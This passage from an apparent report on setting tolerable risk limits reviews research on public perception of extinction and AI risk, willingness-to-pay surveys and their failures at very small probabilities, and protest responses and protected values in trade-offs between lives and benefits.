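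These answers would greatly affect the limits set by a regulator who halved the tolerable probability whenever the harm doubled. If only deaths count, extinction is 1.25 times as bad as the 80% catastrophe, so its limit would be a fifth lower. For someone who finds extinction uniquely bad, it is more than twice as bad, so its limit would be less than half that for the 80% catastrophe, though the survey doesn't show how much less. Schubert and colleagues cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that humanity's future could contain at least 10¹⁶ lives, over a million times the present population. Counting each of those lives equally would make the limit more than a million times lower.

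A follow-up study, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), asked how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it should be society's highest priority. The median answer was 30% among 185 Americans and 40% among 143 people in China. A 30% chance per century is about 1 in 280 a year, some 36 times the highest risk that British regulators let a plant impose on its neighbours. But the survey answers aren't limits on tolerable risk in the regulators' sense, since someone can find a risk intolerable and still think that health care should come first. When another 251 Americans ranked eight social issues, preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

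The percentages also depended on what people had considered first. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, some first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million. Their median threshold for making extinction the top priority was 9.5%, compared with 20% for those who had not considered the city. Yet when asked directly, they were no more willing to put extinction ahead of other issues. The stated percentages are therefore probably a poor guide to people's actual thresholds or priorities.

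### How people rate artificial intelligence

Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025), in *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, asked 300 Italian workers to rate seven digital hazards, including malware, phishing, identity theft and generative AI. About half worked in information technology, so the sample was not purely lay. Generative AI was the only hazard that scored high on both dread and unknown risk, yet it and internet browsing received the lowest ratings for overall risk. Higher dread went with higher perceived risk for all seven hazards, while unfamiliarity had little or no relationship with perceived risk.

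The survey described generative AI as software that produces text, images or videos, and gave ChatGPT as an example, so the answers are weak evidence of what people would think of an AI system that might kill millions. Barisione, Rama and Marolla (2025), in *Between AI fear and digital agency*, studied a different danger, that synthetic content will spread misinformation and weaken democracy. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) uses a large national sample of Americans, but it assumes from theory that AI is novel and hard to control and measures neither quality.

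An alternative is to ask about specific outcomes. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024), 400 American voters and 120 AI experts rated the likelihood and impact of 18 possible harms. Both groups thought existential harms, such as the collapse of civilisation, were less likely than economic or ethical ones but more damaging. Voters rated both likelihood and impact higher than experts did.

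This resembles the old gap over nuclear power, which the public ranked as far riskier than experts did. But Mandel (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, cites a forecasting study that found no such gap. In that study, 912 college graduates put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 2%, and AI experts put it at 3%. The choice of experts may explain the difference. Gruetzemacher and colleagues invited 8,000 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, and 120 took part, while the forecasting study used 32 AI experts in a project about existential risk. If the forecasting study is closer to the truth, regulators can't dismiss public fear of AI as dread that better-informed people don't share.

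### Legitimate concerns or errors

Slovic believed that lay judgments contain wisdom as well as error. Lay people may not know the death rates, but they care about things that experts' estimates leave out, such as whether the people at risk consented and whether they share in the benefits. On this view, it is reasonable to demand a stricter limit for a reactor than for a ski slope. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein was more sceptical in *The Laws of Fear*, a 2002 review of Slovic's work. He thought that lay people who disagree with experts often have the facts wrong, and that strong emotions lead people to ignore how unlikely a harm is. If a regulator bases its limits on such fears, money may go to frightening hazards when it could have saved more lives elsewhere.

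Each of them seems right about some of the qualities. People who know the death rates still have reason to care about consent, and the British limit for the public already reflects the public's lack of choice. Unfamiliarity is more complicated. The reactor accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 caused no immediate deaths, but Slovic argued that people took it as a sign that nobody understood the risk well enough. That is a sensible way to treat evidence about a new technology. But engineers can allow for this doubt by using a more pessimistic estimate of the risk, and a regulator who then also lowered the limit would be counting it twice.

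Of the three influences, dread is the hardest to defend as part of a limit. Living in fear is a harm in itself, but the fear may depend on news coverage. Respondents in 2013 rated skiing and mountain climbing as much more catastrophic than respondents in 1978 did. Fox-Glassman and Weber suspect that this was partly due to heavily reported avalanches, including one that killed three skiers and another that killed five people. News coverage would be a strange reason to tighten a safety limit.

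Unlike dread, irreversibility is a property of the disaster itself. Correcting for people's failure to consider it would probably make a limit stricter, whereas correcting for dread would usually loosen it. But how bad it is to lose the future is a moral question, and lay people have no settled view on part of it. Schubert's American respondents averaged 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to neutral, when asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. A regulator would also have to choose between the answers people gave before the reminder and those they gave after it. People considered more in their later answers, but an equally true reminder that the smaller catastrophe would kill over six billion people might have shifted those answers back.

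## Willingness-to-pay surveys and their failure at very small probabilities

People can say they want cars to be eight times safer without giving anything up, so economists ask how much of their own money they would pay for a stated reduction in risk. Governments use the answers to decide how much to spend on preventing a death, which affects how much risk remains.

### What respondents have to do

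The most direct technique is contingent valuation, which asks people what they would pay for something if it were on sale. *The Value of Statistical Life for Adults and Children* (Balmford, Bateman and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 300 parents in the Cambridgeshire area. The parents imagined a product that would lower their risk of dying over the next ten years by 5 in 1,000. It had no other benefits, and neither the health service nor an insurer would pay for it. They sorted cards showing amounts of money by whether they would pay them, then named the most they would pay. Other surveys suggest a price, then raise it if the respondent accepts and lower it if they refuse.

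In choice experiments, respondents choose between options that differ in price and risk, such as two cars, rather than stating the most they would pay. Researchers use many such choices to estimate how people trade money against risk. If about half the respondents choose a car that costs £100 more and lowers the yearly risk of death by 5 in 100,000, the typical respondent would pay roughly £100 for that reduction. Magat, Viscusi and Huber (1988), in *Paired Comparison and Contingent Valuation Approaches to Morbidity Risk Valuation*, compared a closely related technique with contingent valuation, using the risk of illness from chemical products. The paired choices gave higher values in all four applications, so the format of the question affects the result.

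A standard gamble leaves money out. Respondents imagine that they will certainly suffer an illness unless they take a treatment that will either cure them or kill them. The researcher varies the risk of death until respondents find the two options equally good. Someone who would accept a risk of death of up to 2% to escape permanent knee pain is treating the pain as 2% as bad as death.

### From a price to the risk that remains

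To turn willingness to pay into a value of preventing a fatality, economists divide it by the change in probability:

value of preventing a fatality = willingness to pay / change in probability

Suppose 100,000 people would each pay £20 to lower their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay £2 million and should expect one fewer death among them. The formula gives the same figure: £20 ÷ (1/100,000) = £2 million. None of them has put a price on certain death, and Balmford and colleagues think it would be wrong to ask people to, partly because the answer would depend on how much money they have.

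Official values vary. The British Department for Transport used £1.83 million in 2016. The US Environmental Protection Agency's draft guidelines recommended $5.8 million, a figure the agency described at a workshop whose papers are collected in *Valuing Health for Environmental Policy with Special Emphasis on Children's Health Issues* (Hsu, 1999). This was a central estimate from 26 studies, with a range of $0.7 million to $16.3 million. Most of those studies inferred the value from wages, and the rest used contingent valuation.

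These values enter safety regulation through the ALARP rule, which compares the cost of a safety measure with its benefit. According to HM Treasury's *Managing risks to the public* (2005), willingness to pay can measure part of that benefit. The value of preventing a fatality expresses it in pounds.

Imagine a plant with 10,000 neighbours, each of whom runs a yearly risk of 1 in 20,000. Over 20 years, the plant should kill ten of them. The operator could take three measures:

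| Measure | Deaths prevented over 20 years | Cost | Cost per death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 5 | £10 million | £2 million |
| Containment wall | 3 | £30 million | £10 million |
| Automatic shutdown | 1 | £40 million | £40 million |

Suppose the regulator considers a cost grossly disproportionate if it is more than three times the benefit. If preventing a death is valued at £2 million, the operator must spend up to £6 million per death prevented. It installs only the filter, which leaves a yearly risk of 1 in 40,000. If the value is £5 million, it must also build the wall, and the risk falls to 1 in 100,000. If the value is £20 million, it must take all three measures, and the risk falls to 1 in 200,000. The value taken from the survey therefore determines the remaining risk, although nobody asked the neighbours what risk they would tolerate.

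### The same £20 for a tenth of the protection

The formula assumes that people would pay about a tenth as much for a reduction a tenth the size. Someone who would pay £20 for a 1-in-100,000 reduction should then pay about £2 for 1 in a million. If they still offer £20, the value of preventing a fatality rises from £2 million to £20 million, and if they offer £20 for 1 in 10 million, it rises to £200 million. In the plant example, the move from £2 million to £20 million would cut the remaining risk to a fifth, even though the neighbours had offered the same amount.

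Willingness-to-pay surveys often show scope insensitivity, meaning that answers barely change with the size of the risk reduction. In a paper in Hsu's collection, Alan Krupnick and colleagues describe a 1985 British survey in which people offered about as much to reduce the risk of death on a bus trip by 1 in 100,000 as by 7 in 100,000. James Hammitt and John Graham found much the same when they asked Americans about air bags. Respondents would pay only 23% more for a reduction of 10 in 10,000 than for 5 in 10,000, when they should have paid about twice as much. They would pay only 6% more for a reduction of 15 in 10,000 than for 10 in 10,000, instead of 50% more. Nearly a third of the respondents did not know that 5 in 100,000 is less than 1 in 10,000.

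The Cambridgeshire parents gave an even clearer example. Some first said what they would pay to lower their own risk by 1 in 1,000, and others what they would pay to lower it by 5 in 1,000. The averages were £441 and £448, which imply values of £441,000 and about £90,000 for preventing one death. Parents who first answered for their child were much more consistent, offering £1,047 and £4,187 on average for the same two reductions. So people don't always ignore the size of a reduction, but a regulator cannot tell in advance when they will.

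Respondents can have good reasons for offering amounts that are not proportional to the reduction in risk. A family that can afford £1,000 may not be able to afford £5,000, but this cannot explain why someone would offer the same £20 for each of two small reductions of different sizes. Respondents may also disbelieve the stated risk. A driver who thinks air bags are equally useful whatever the interviewer says would sensibly offer the same amount each time. But the analyst still divides that amount by the interviewer's probability, so the result does not measure how much the driver values a reduction in risk.

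The problem extends to familiar dangers too. Balmford and colleagues asked 99 students what they would pay to avoid various chances of losing £75. They offered an average of £6.21 to remove a 1-in-10 chance and £19.55 to remove a 5-in-10 chance, about three times as much for a risk five times larger. When the 1-in-10 chance was written as 100 in 1,000, the average offer was £14.49, although the expected loss was £7.50 in both versions.

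Krupnick and colleagues point out that a researcher can help produce a "reasonable" value by choosing the size of the risk reduction. If people will offer about £20 for any small reduction, asking them to value a reduction of 1 in 100,000 gives a figure close to the official British one. A regulator who uses that figure relies on the researcher's choice of question as much as on public preferences.

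### Telling small probabilities apart

To say what a reduction in risk is worth, people have to be able to tell one small probability from another. Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001), in *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, tested whether they can, using descriptions of a chemical plant. In one experiment, summarised in *Ignoring Disaster* (Kunreuther and Pauly 2001), the fictitious plant stood on the outskirts of a New Jersey city and might release a toxic chemical that could kill people living nearby. The researchers set the probability at 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million, and told respondents the risk of dying in a car accident for comparison. Respondents judging the plant's safety could not distinguish between the three probabilities, even though the largest was a hundred times the smallest.

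Changes in probability can matter even less when the probability is ambiguous. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* (Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger, 2012) reports an insurance experiment in which raising an ambiguous probability of loss by a factor of 1,000 had almost no effect on what people would pay. The amount depended much more on how worried they were than on how likely they thought the loss was. Many would pay nothing, while others would pay surprisingly large amounts.

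Such results fit Sunstein's view that strong emotions lead people to ignore how unlikely a harm is. In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) grants that large differences in probability often still matter. He also expects markets to correct some of the error, since customers who overpay for safety lose money, but surveys lack this correction.

People often show little interest in probabilities. Kunreuther and Pauly cite an experiment on risky business decisions in which only 22% of participants asked for probabilities. Fewer than 20% of another group, who received precise probabilities, mentioned them when explaining their thinking.

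### Ignoring a rare loss or overpaying to avoid it

In a survey about risks to life, nobody can prove a particular answer wrong. Experiments with small amounts of money allow a better check, because researchers can calculate what insurance is worth. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, had people bid for insurance against losing $4 of real money, with the probability of loss ranging from 1% to 90%. The average bid was close to the expected loss except at 1%, where some people bid nothing and others bid far more than the insurance was worth.

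An earlier report, *Risk Communication for Superfund Sites* (McClelland, Schulze and colleagues, 1987), describes a version in which participants without insurance lost $40 if a red poker chip was drawn from a bag. The researchers showed participants the one red chip and 99 white ones before putting them in the bag. The expected loss was 40 cents a round, but the most common bid for insurance was $1 and the second most common was zero. The researchers repeated the draw more than 100 times. People who always bought insurance spent about $100 per 100 rounds to avoid an expected loss of $40, and many regular buyers went broke. According to the report, they left bewildered because they thought they had been playing it safe.

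McClelland and colleagues suggest that people first decide whether a small risk is worth thinking about. Those who dismiss it bid zero for insurance. The others start by imagining the loss and then lower their concern because it may not happen, but not by enough. Averaging can hide both mistakes. If half the participants bid nothing and the other half bid 80 cents, the average is 40 cents, although nobody valued the insurance at that amount.

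Dismissing a small risk can be sensible because, as in Kunreuther and Pauly's model, finding out about it takes time and effort. A 1-in-a-million chance of losing a £100,000 house is an expected loss of 10p, which would hardly justify an hour of reading about insurance. But this is a poor reason for a regulator to place no value on reducing a risk to life. In the Cambridgeshire survey, 61% of parents would pay nothing to lower their own risk of death by 1 in 1,000, but only about 1% would pay nothing to avoid a certain illness or injury. Some of the zeros may be protest answers from people who reject the question.

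The 1987 report concludes that ignoring the red chip was a better strategy than overpaying for insurance. This is true for a $40 loss in a game with more than 100 rounds, where a player who loses can carry on, but it would be bad advice for a loss that ends the game.

### How people weight probabilities

Prospect theory, by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, gives a mathematical description of the tendency to overpay. An expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability *p*. Prospect theory replaces *p* with a decision weight π(*p*), which is larger than *p* when the probability is small. One common formula gives small probabilities of loss a weight of roughly *p*^0.7. A 1-in-100 chance then counts as about 4 in 100, and a 1-in-100,000 chance as about 32 in 100,000.

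With this formula, making the probability ten times smaller makes its weight only about five times smaller. Someone who would pay £20 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk would pay about £4, instead of £2, to remove a 1-in-a-million risk. The implied value of preventing a fatality would double to £4 million, and double again with every further tenfold reduction. So probability weighting can explain why people would offer more than £2 for the smaller risk, but not why they would offer the same £20 for both. Kahneman and Tversky thought their weights were unreliable for extreme probabilities, because people may either ignore a highly unlikely event or give it too much weight.

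People also pay extra to remove a risk completely. Kunreuther and Pauly describe a survey about an insect spray that caused 30 poisonings for every 10,000 bottles sold. Respondents would pay about $2 more per bottle to halve the risk and $8 more to remove it. They would therefore pay $2 per bottle to prevent the first 15 poisonings and another $6 to prevent the other 15. A survey about eliminating a risk could produce a much higher value than one about reducing a larger risk by the same amount, and engineers can rarely eliminate a risk.

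Prospect theory mainly describes decisions in which people are told the probabilities. In everyday life, people learn about risks by noticing how often things go wrong, and experiments suggest that people who learn this way tend to give rare events too little weight. One reason is that they may never encounter the event. Someone who draws a chip 20 times from a bag with one red chip in 100, returning it each time, has an 82% chance of never seeing red. If an event has a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000, someone who lives 80 years has a more than 99.9% chance of never experiencing it.

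Recent experience can affect people's decisions even when they know the probability. The participants in the poker-chip experiment had seen how many red chips went into the bag, but their bids drifted down during long runs of white chips and rose after a red one. Sunstein notes that the share of people with earthquake insurance rises sharply after an earthquake and then declines as memories fade. The amount survey respondents say they would pay for safety may therefore depend on how recently a disaster happened. If a disaster has never happened, respondents can rely only on the survey's description of it.

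### Pictures, comparisons and practice

Researchers have tried to help people understand the numbers, with some success. Phaedra Corso, Hammitt and Graham tested three visual aids in a telephone survey of 1,104 Americans. Hsu's collection includes their preliminary results. Each respondent considered a side-impact air bag that would lower the yearly risk of dying in a car crash from either 2.5 or 2.0 in 10,000 to 1.5 in 10,000. The first reduction is twice the second, so willingness to pay should have been about twice as high.

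Some respondents had received a sheet of 25,000 dots by post. Others had a ladder of familiar risks, on a linear or logarithmic scale, and the rest had no visual aid. The last column below gives approximate 95% ranges calculated from the reported standard errors.

| Visual aid | Respondents | Willingness to pay for the larger reduction, relative to the smaller | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
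| None | 277 | 1.10 | 0.7 to 1.6 |
| Linear scale | 288 | 1.37 | 0.9 to 2.0 |
| Logarithmic scale | 264 | 1.65 | 1.1 to 2.4 |
| Dots | 275 | 1.92 | 1.3 to 2.9 |

The answers with the dots were close to the correct ratio of 2, but the ranges overlap so much that the study cannot show whether dots are better than a logarithmic scale. It also tested only a twofold difference between fairly large risks. Showing one dot in a million would take 40 such sheets, and one in 10 million would take 400. Verbal comparisons are easier to extend to small probabilities, but the evidence for them is weaker. Hammitt and Graham had told some of their earlier respondents that a risk of 20 in 100,000 was like 105 minutes in a year, but the comparison did not make their answers more sensitive to the size of the risk reduction.

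The chemical-plant experiments led Kunreuther and colleagues to conclude that people can judge differences between low probabilities only if they get fairly rich information about the context. They suggested giving people several comparison scenarios at different points on the probability scale, because a single figure for car accidents is not enough to let them draw on their own feelings about the risks. But the scenarios may also influence the answers. A plant will probably seem safer next to mountain climbing than next to a train journey, even if both comparisons are accurate.

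People can take a risk more seriously when it is stated over a longer period. Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues (2002), in *High Stakes Decision Making*, cite evidence that managers pay more attention to an earthquake risk of 1 in 5 over the 25-year life of a plant than to 1 in 100 a year, though the two figures describe nearly the same risk. A longer period helps little with the smallest probabilities, since a yearly risk of 1 in a million is only about 1 in 12,500 over 80 years. The regulator is also left with two different reactions to the same risk and no obvious reason to prefer either.

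Practice with probabilities has not been enough to make survey answers consistent. Some students offered different amounts to avoid risks of 1 in 10 and 100 in 1,000, which are equal, even though they had answered warm-up questions about probability and seen diagrams of the risks.

### Splitting the question in two

A British research project made a more thorough attempt to fix the problem. In its first part, respondents discussed safety in groups before their interviews and had ample opportunity to revise their answers afterwards, but their answers still changed too little with the size of the safety improvement. Carthy, Chilton and colleagues (1998), in *On the Contingent Valuation of Safety and the Safety of Contingent Valuation*, then broke the question into steps that people might find easier. In this chained method, respondents say what they would pay to avoid a non-fatal injury that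 is otherwise certain, and separately judge how bad that injury is compared with death.

For the comparison with death, respondents imagine that they will die without treatment and must choose between two treatments. Treatment A has a small probability θ of killing them, usually 1 in 1,000, and otherwise leaves them with the injury. Treatment B has a probability π of killing them and otherwise restores them to full health. The researcher varies π until they find the treatments equally good. If *D* is the badness of death and *I* is the badness of the injury, then

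π*D* = θ*D* + (1 − θ)*I*

so death is (1 − θ)/(π − θ) times as bad as the injury. Multiplying this by the amount the person would pay to avoid the injury gives the value of preventing a fatality.

Balmford and colleagues tried the method on the Cambridgeshire parents. The median parent would pay £5,000 to avoid an injury that left permanent hip pain, and would accept a 25 in 1,000 risk of death from treatment B. Death is then 0.999/0.024, or about 42, times as bad as the injury, which gives a value of about £208,000. For someone who would also pay £5,000 but would accept a risk of only 3 in 1,000, the value is about £2.5 million, and at 2 in 1,000 it is about £5 million. The method removes the small probability from the question about money, but the result still depends heavily on how well people distinguish between small probabilities.

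This makes extreme results common. The average value for the parents' own lives, using the same injury, was £11.4 million, while the median was about £268,000. Removing the highest and lowest 5% of values reduced the average to £1.3 million. Carthy and colleagues had only 167 respondents, and they left out one high value that would have made their average more than seven times the median. Several British government departments have nevertheless used values based on their study.

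Balmford and colleagues then surveyed 996 parents across the United Kingdom to test whether the method was consistent. In one version, parents said what they would pay to avoid a permanent stomach illness and what risk of death they would accept to escape it. Another version added a step by starting with a year of the same illness, and parents said what risk of the permanent illness they would accept to escape that year. Both versions should have given the same value for preventing a death.

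The two chains gave very different values for the parents' own lives. The median was £220,000 with the shorter chain and £3.69 million with the longer one. The averages were £1.7 billion and £333 trillion, even after the researchers had removed the highest and lowest 5% of values. The median answers show how such a gap can arise. Parents would pay £3,600 to avoid the year of illness, and would accept a 7.5% risk of permanent illness to escape it. Dividing £3,600 by 7.5% implies that they would pay £48,000 to avoid the permanent illness, but the median answer to that question was £6,000.

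The first card respondents saw also influenced their answers. The cards showed amounts from £60 to £6 million in random order, and respondents whose first amount was ten times higher gave final answers about twice as high. The two chains give different values even at the median, where extreme answers have little effect. Removing extreme answers, as defenders of the method recommend, gives more plausible values but is therefore unlikely to eliminate the difference between the chains.

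### When neither the payer nor the money survives

The formula can still produce a number for human extinction. If eight billion people would each pay £20 to make extinction less likely by 1 in 100,000, they would pay £160 billion. The expected number of deaths would fall by 80,000, so the value of preventing each death would be £2 million, as before. But the 80,000 is an average of two very different outcomes, one in which the money makes no difference to anyone's survival and one in which it saves all eight billion people.

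When a programme prevents separate deaths, most of those who pay would have survived anyway, and they give up £20 that they could have spent on something else. If they keep the money and die, their families can inherit it. After extinction, the money is worth nothing to anyone. The loss of that value hardly affects what a person should pay to remove a tiny risk, because they will almost certainly be alive to miss the money. As the risk grows, they have less reason to keep it. Someone facing certain extinction might pay everything they own to prevent it, and their answer would then measure their wealth. At £2 million per life, eight billion lives come to £16 quadrillion, nearly two centuries of the world's current economic output, which nobody could pay.

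Extinction also rules out compensation, because nobody would be left to pay or receive it. The poker-chip players could insure one another for 40 cents a round because most would draw white chips, and their payments would cover the losses of those who drew red. No insurer can cover a loss that also destroys the insurer and everyone who might make a claim. An official who approves an ordinary risk because its benefits outweigh its costs can at least say that those who gain could compensate those who lose, but that defense doesn't apply to a risk of extinction.

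The surveys also leave out much of what extinction would destroy. Krupnick and colleagues say that the proper measure for life-saving programmes is what people would pay to reduce the risks to themselves alone. By this measure, a risk of extinction has the same price as a traffic risk that gives each person the same chance of death. People who would have lived later cannot answer the surveys, and the measure excludes respondents' concern for them.

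A survey could ask what people would pay to reduce the risk of human extinction instead of the risk of their own death. Dividing the answer by the reduction in risk would give a value for humanity's survival, but that value would be just as unstable. If people offered £20 each for a reduction of 1 in 100,000 and the same £20 for a reduction of 1 in a million, the value calculated from the second answer would be ten times the value calculated from the first.

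## People who refuse to trade lives against benefits

Some of the Cambridgeshire parents who would pay nothing to reduce their own risk of death may have been short of money or unconcerned about the risk. Others may have given protest answers because they valued safety but objected to putting a price on it. The formula for the value of preventing a fatality can't account for such answers, so an analyst has to decide how to handle them before applying it.

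### Zeros, impossible sums and silence

The most common protest is a bid of zero from someone who values the thing on offer. *Protest Bidders in Contingent Valuation*, by Halstead, Luloff and Stevens, describes a 1989 postal survey that asked New England households to contribute to managing bald eagles, wild turkeys or coyotes. Of the 305 bids, 68% were zero, although most respondents said these animals were somewhat or very important to them.

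Other people answer with an impossible sum. *Distinguishing protest responses in contingent valuation* (Frey and Pirscher, 2019) reports a German survey about farm animals in which 20 people entered extremely high figures, such as 9999999, for the extra cents they would pay. Lim and Baron note that many people refuse to name any amount when researchers ask what compensation they would accept for a loss. Recording even one such refusal as a demand for infinite compensation makes the average infinite, whatever the other answers are.

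People asked about risk itself can reply that no level is acceptable, or they can choose not to return the questionnaire. Only 37.5% of the New England households replied, and Halstead and colleagues could not tell how many of the others were protesting.

### Sorting protests from true zeros

Researchers usually identify protests by asking people who bid zero why they did so. In the New England survey, people who declined could say that the suggested amount was too high, that the money should come from taxes and licence fees, that the animal was worth nothing to them, or that it mattered but they refused to put a dollar value on it. They could also write in another reason. Halstead and colleagues counted 98 of the 207 zero bids as protests because those people gave the answer about taxes and fees or refused to give a dollar value. But 42% of the people who bid zero chose "other", and the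 researchers acknowledged that a fixed list of reasons can lead people towards an answer.

The reasons people give can also be ambiguous. *Willingness to pay for an early warning system for infectious diseases* reports that 57% of people who bid zero said the system was a task for government. The researchers excluded them as protesters. Yet someone who gives this reason may be willing to pay higher taxes for the system, or may not care about it.

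People who offer money can also object to the question, but researchers often don't ask them for their reasons. Frey and Pirscher asked nearly all of their 1,335 respondents for theirs. They found that 8.7% were protesters if the definition required both a protest reason and at least one zero bid, and 32.3% if a protest reason was enough. Their list of protest reasons included finding the question too difficult or needing more information, which sounds more like confusion than protest.

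Meyerhoff and Liebe's *Determinants of protest responses in environmental valuation* (2010) examined 254 samples from 157 studies. On average, 18% of answers were protests, and the highest share was 59%, according to Frey and Pirscher's summary. Meyerhoff and Liebe found that most studies did not adequately report how they identified or handled protests.

Some of the variation comes from the subject of the survey. Mørkbak, Olsen and Meyerhoff (2010), in *A meta-study investigating the sources of protest behaviour in stated preference surveys*, compared ten surveys. Protesters made up 3.1% of respondents in a survey about safer chicken fillets, 39.9% in one about flood protection in Denmark, and 55.7% in one about protecting the Wadden Sea coast from rising seas. People are used to paying for chicken in shops, but may expect the state to provide sea defences. Protests were also less likely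 when people would pay through taxes, and more likely when they had to name an amount themselves. The percentages are not strictly comparable, because only some of the surveys counted people who answered "don't know" about their reasons as protesters.

### What exclusion does to the average

Suppose 1,000 people are asked what they would pay to lower their yearly risk of death by 1 in 50,000. 300 protest, and the other 700 offer £40 on average. If the analyst drops the protesters, the mean is £40 and the value of preventing a fatality is £2 million. If the analyst counts them as zeros, including those who protested because they think no sum is enough for a life, the mean is £28 and the value is £1.4 million. Under a rule that operators must spend up to three times the benefit, counting the protesters as zeros lowers the most an operator would have to spend per death prevented from £6 million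 to £4.2 million.

Halstead and colleagues describe another option, which is to assign each protester the amount offered by people of similar age, income and education. If those people offered £30 on average, the overall mean would be £37.

Researchers usually drop protesters, which assumes that protesters would have offered the same average amount as everyone else. Halstead and colleagues point out that the true amount could be higher or lower. Protesters also tended to have lower incomes than other respondents in the German survey, the early-warning survey and the ten surveys that Mørkbak and colleagues compared, so excluding them gives richer people more influence over the result.

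One argument for counting protests as zeros, cited by Halstead and colleagues, is that respondents are valuing a whole policy, including how they would pay for it. A person who would rather lose the eagles than donate to a private fund places no value on that policy. Counting their response as zero makes sense if the government is deciding whether to set up the fund, but less sense for a general value of preventing a fatality, which officials apply to many policies with different ways of paying.

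How researchers treat protesters doesn't always affect the result much. Frey and Pirscher's respondents offered an average of €2.89 extra per kilogram of pork to give pigs more space. Excluding protesters raised this average to €3.09 under the narrow definition and €3.01 under the broad one. Excluding unusually high bids had a much larger effect, lowering it to €2.10.

### Rules about causing harm

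Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, proposed that people refuse trade-offs because they hold absolute rules about actions. If the rule is against killing, they object to taking part in it, as well as to the resulting deaths. Baron and Spranca predicted that such people would care little about the amount of harm, feel morally obliged to follow the rule, become angry at proposed trade-offs and deny that trade-offs were necessary. In five studies, each of these tendencies was associated with refusing to trade.

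Lim and Baron tested the theory on students in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States, using 20 actions such as exporting toxic waste to poorer countries. In 54.5% of their answers, students said the action should not be allowed under any circumstances. The researchers picked actions likely to provoke this response, so the figure doesn't show how common protected values are in general. When students opposed an action absolutely, 84% thought it wrong to own any investment in a company or government that did it, compared with 51% when they would have allowed the action for a large enough benefit. Absolute opponents were also less likely to think the action would be worse if twice as many people did it (36%, compared with 50%).

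This suggests another explanation for scope insensitivity. People who offer the same amount for a large and a small reduction in risk may think it wrong to expose anyone to the hazard at all, in which case the odds matter little to them. The evidence is mixed. *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?* measured preferences in two ways, and only one reproduced the earlier finding.

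People also apply rules about actions less strictly to harm they merely allow. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, asked people how many children a vaccine could kill before they would refuse to use it to save 1,000 others. Across eight such problems, people would typically act only if doing so caused less than about half the harm it prevented. Those with protected values tended to accept even less. A person who tolerates no deaths from a new reactor might therefore tolerate some from a landslide that the council could have prevented, even if the probabilities were the same.

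### Anger at the question

Asking people to trade lives against benefits sometimes offends them. Fiske and Tetlock observe in *Taboo Trade-offs* that people asked to put a price on their children find the question immoral as well as difficult.

In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues had 228 people each read one version of a story about a hospital director. In some versions, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on other needs, such as equipment and salaries. The researchers combined participants' judgments of the director into an outrage score from 1 to 7. The score averaged 1.5 when he quickly chose to save the boy and 3.4 when he did so after long thought. The boy lived in both versions, but participants were angry that the director had seriously considered spending the money elsewhere.

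Other participants read that two boys needed the only available liver. They judged the director more favorably when the decision took long thought, with an average score of 3.2 instead of 4.4. Tetlock and colleagues call a choice between two lives a tragic trade-off and a choice between a life and money a taboo one.

A regulator who spends years weighing deaths against the price of electricity is in much the same position as the director who thought for a long time about the money. People might be more willing to compare deaths from reactor accidents with deaths from air pollution, but their answers would not show how much risk they would accept for cheaper power.

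People also disagree about which trade-offs are taboo. In another experiment, Tetlock and colleagues asked members of student political groups about buying and selling things like votes, human organs and adoption rights. Conservatives, liberals and socialists were outraged, but libertarians were hardly bothered. The number of refusals in a survey will therefore depend partly on the participants' politics.

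### Whether refusals hold

Baron and Leshner tested how firm refusals are in seven small experiments, mostly with students. In one, 80% of participants said that exposing steelworkers to hazardous chemicals was unacceptable however great the benefits, and 88% said the same about building a water system with pipes containing lead. An interviewer then asked them to think of benefits that might justify each action they had ruled out. They could for about half of these actions but withdrew only about 10% of their refusals. Refusals fell more in a later experiment, from 48% to 34% on the issues people had to reconsider, but barely changed on the others.

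Low probabilities made a larger difference. Baron and Leshner asked 49 people to act as regulators and decide whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. The possible harms ranged from stomach aches to the extinction of several species, and included the death of one in every million people who ate the wheat. The table shows how often people approved the wheat when its benefits were certain. The "absolute refusal" column covers cases in which they said that the wheat was acceptable only if it did no harm, or that it was unacceptable even then.

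| Chance of harm | Approval despite absolute refusal | Approval in other cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 43% | 86% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 28% | 72% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 51% |
| 1 in 10 | 8% | 34% |

Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held". The table only partly supports this, since people still withheld approval in 57% of the absolute cases when the chance of harm was 1 in 10 million. As Baron and Leshner note, those who approved may have treated such a small chance as zero, in which case they had not agreed to trade anything. Baron and Leshner reply that a policy applies to many decisions, so a small chance of harm in each will eventually add up to actual harm.

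The order of the questions also affected the answers. In the last experiment, people accepted harm to something they had protected in 36% of cases if they judged specific risks before stating their general rules, but in only 18% if they stated the rules first.

Rewording may not sway the most committed people. *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* reports an experiment on environmental choices in which describing outcomes as gains or losses strongly affected people with few protected values but not those with strong ones. It is also unclear whether people would soften in the same way about a catastrophe, because the deadliest harm in the wheat experiment was one death per million people who ate the wheat.

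### When a majority says zero

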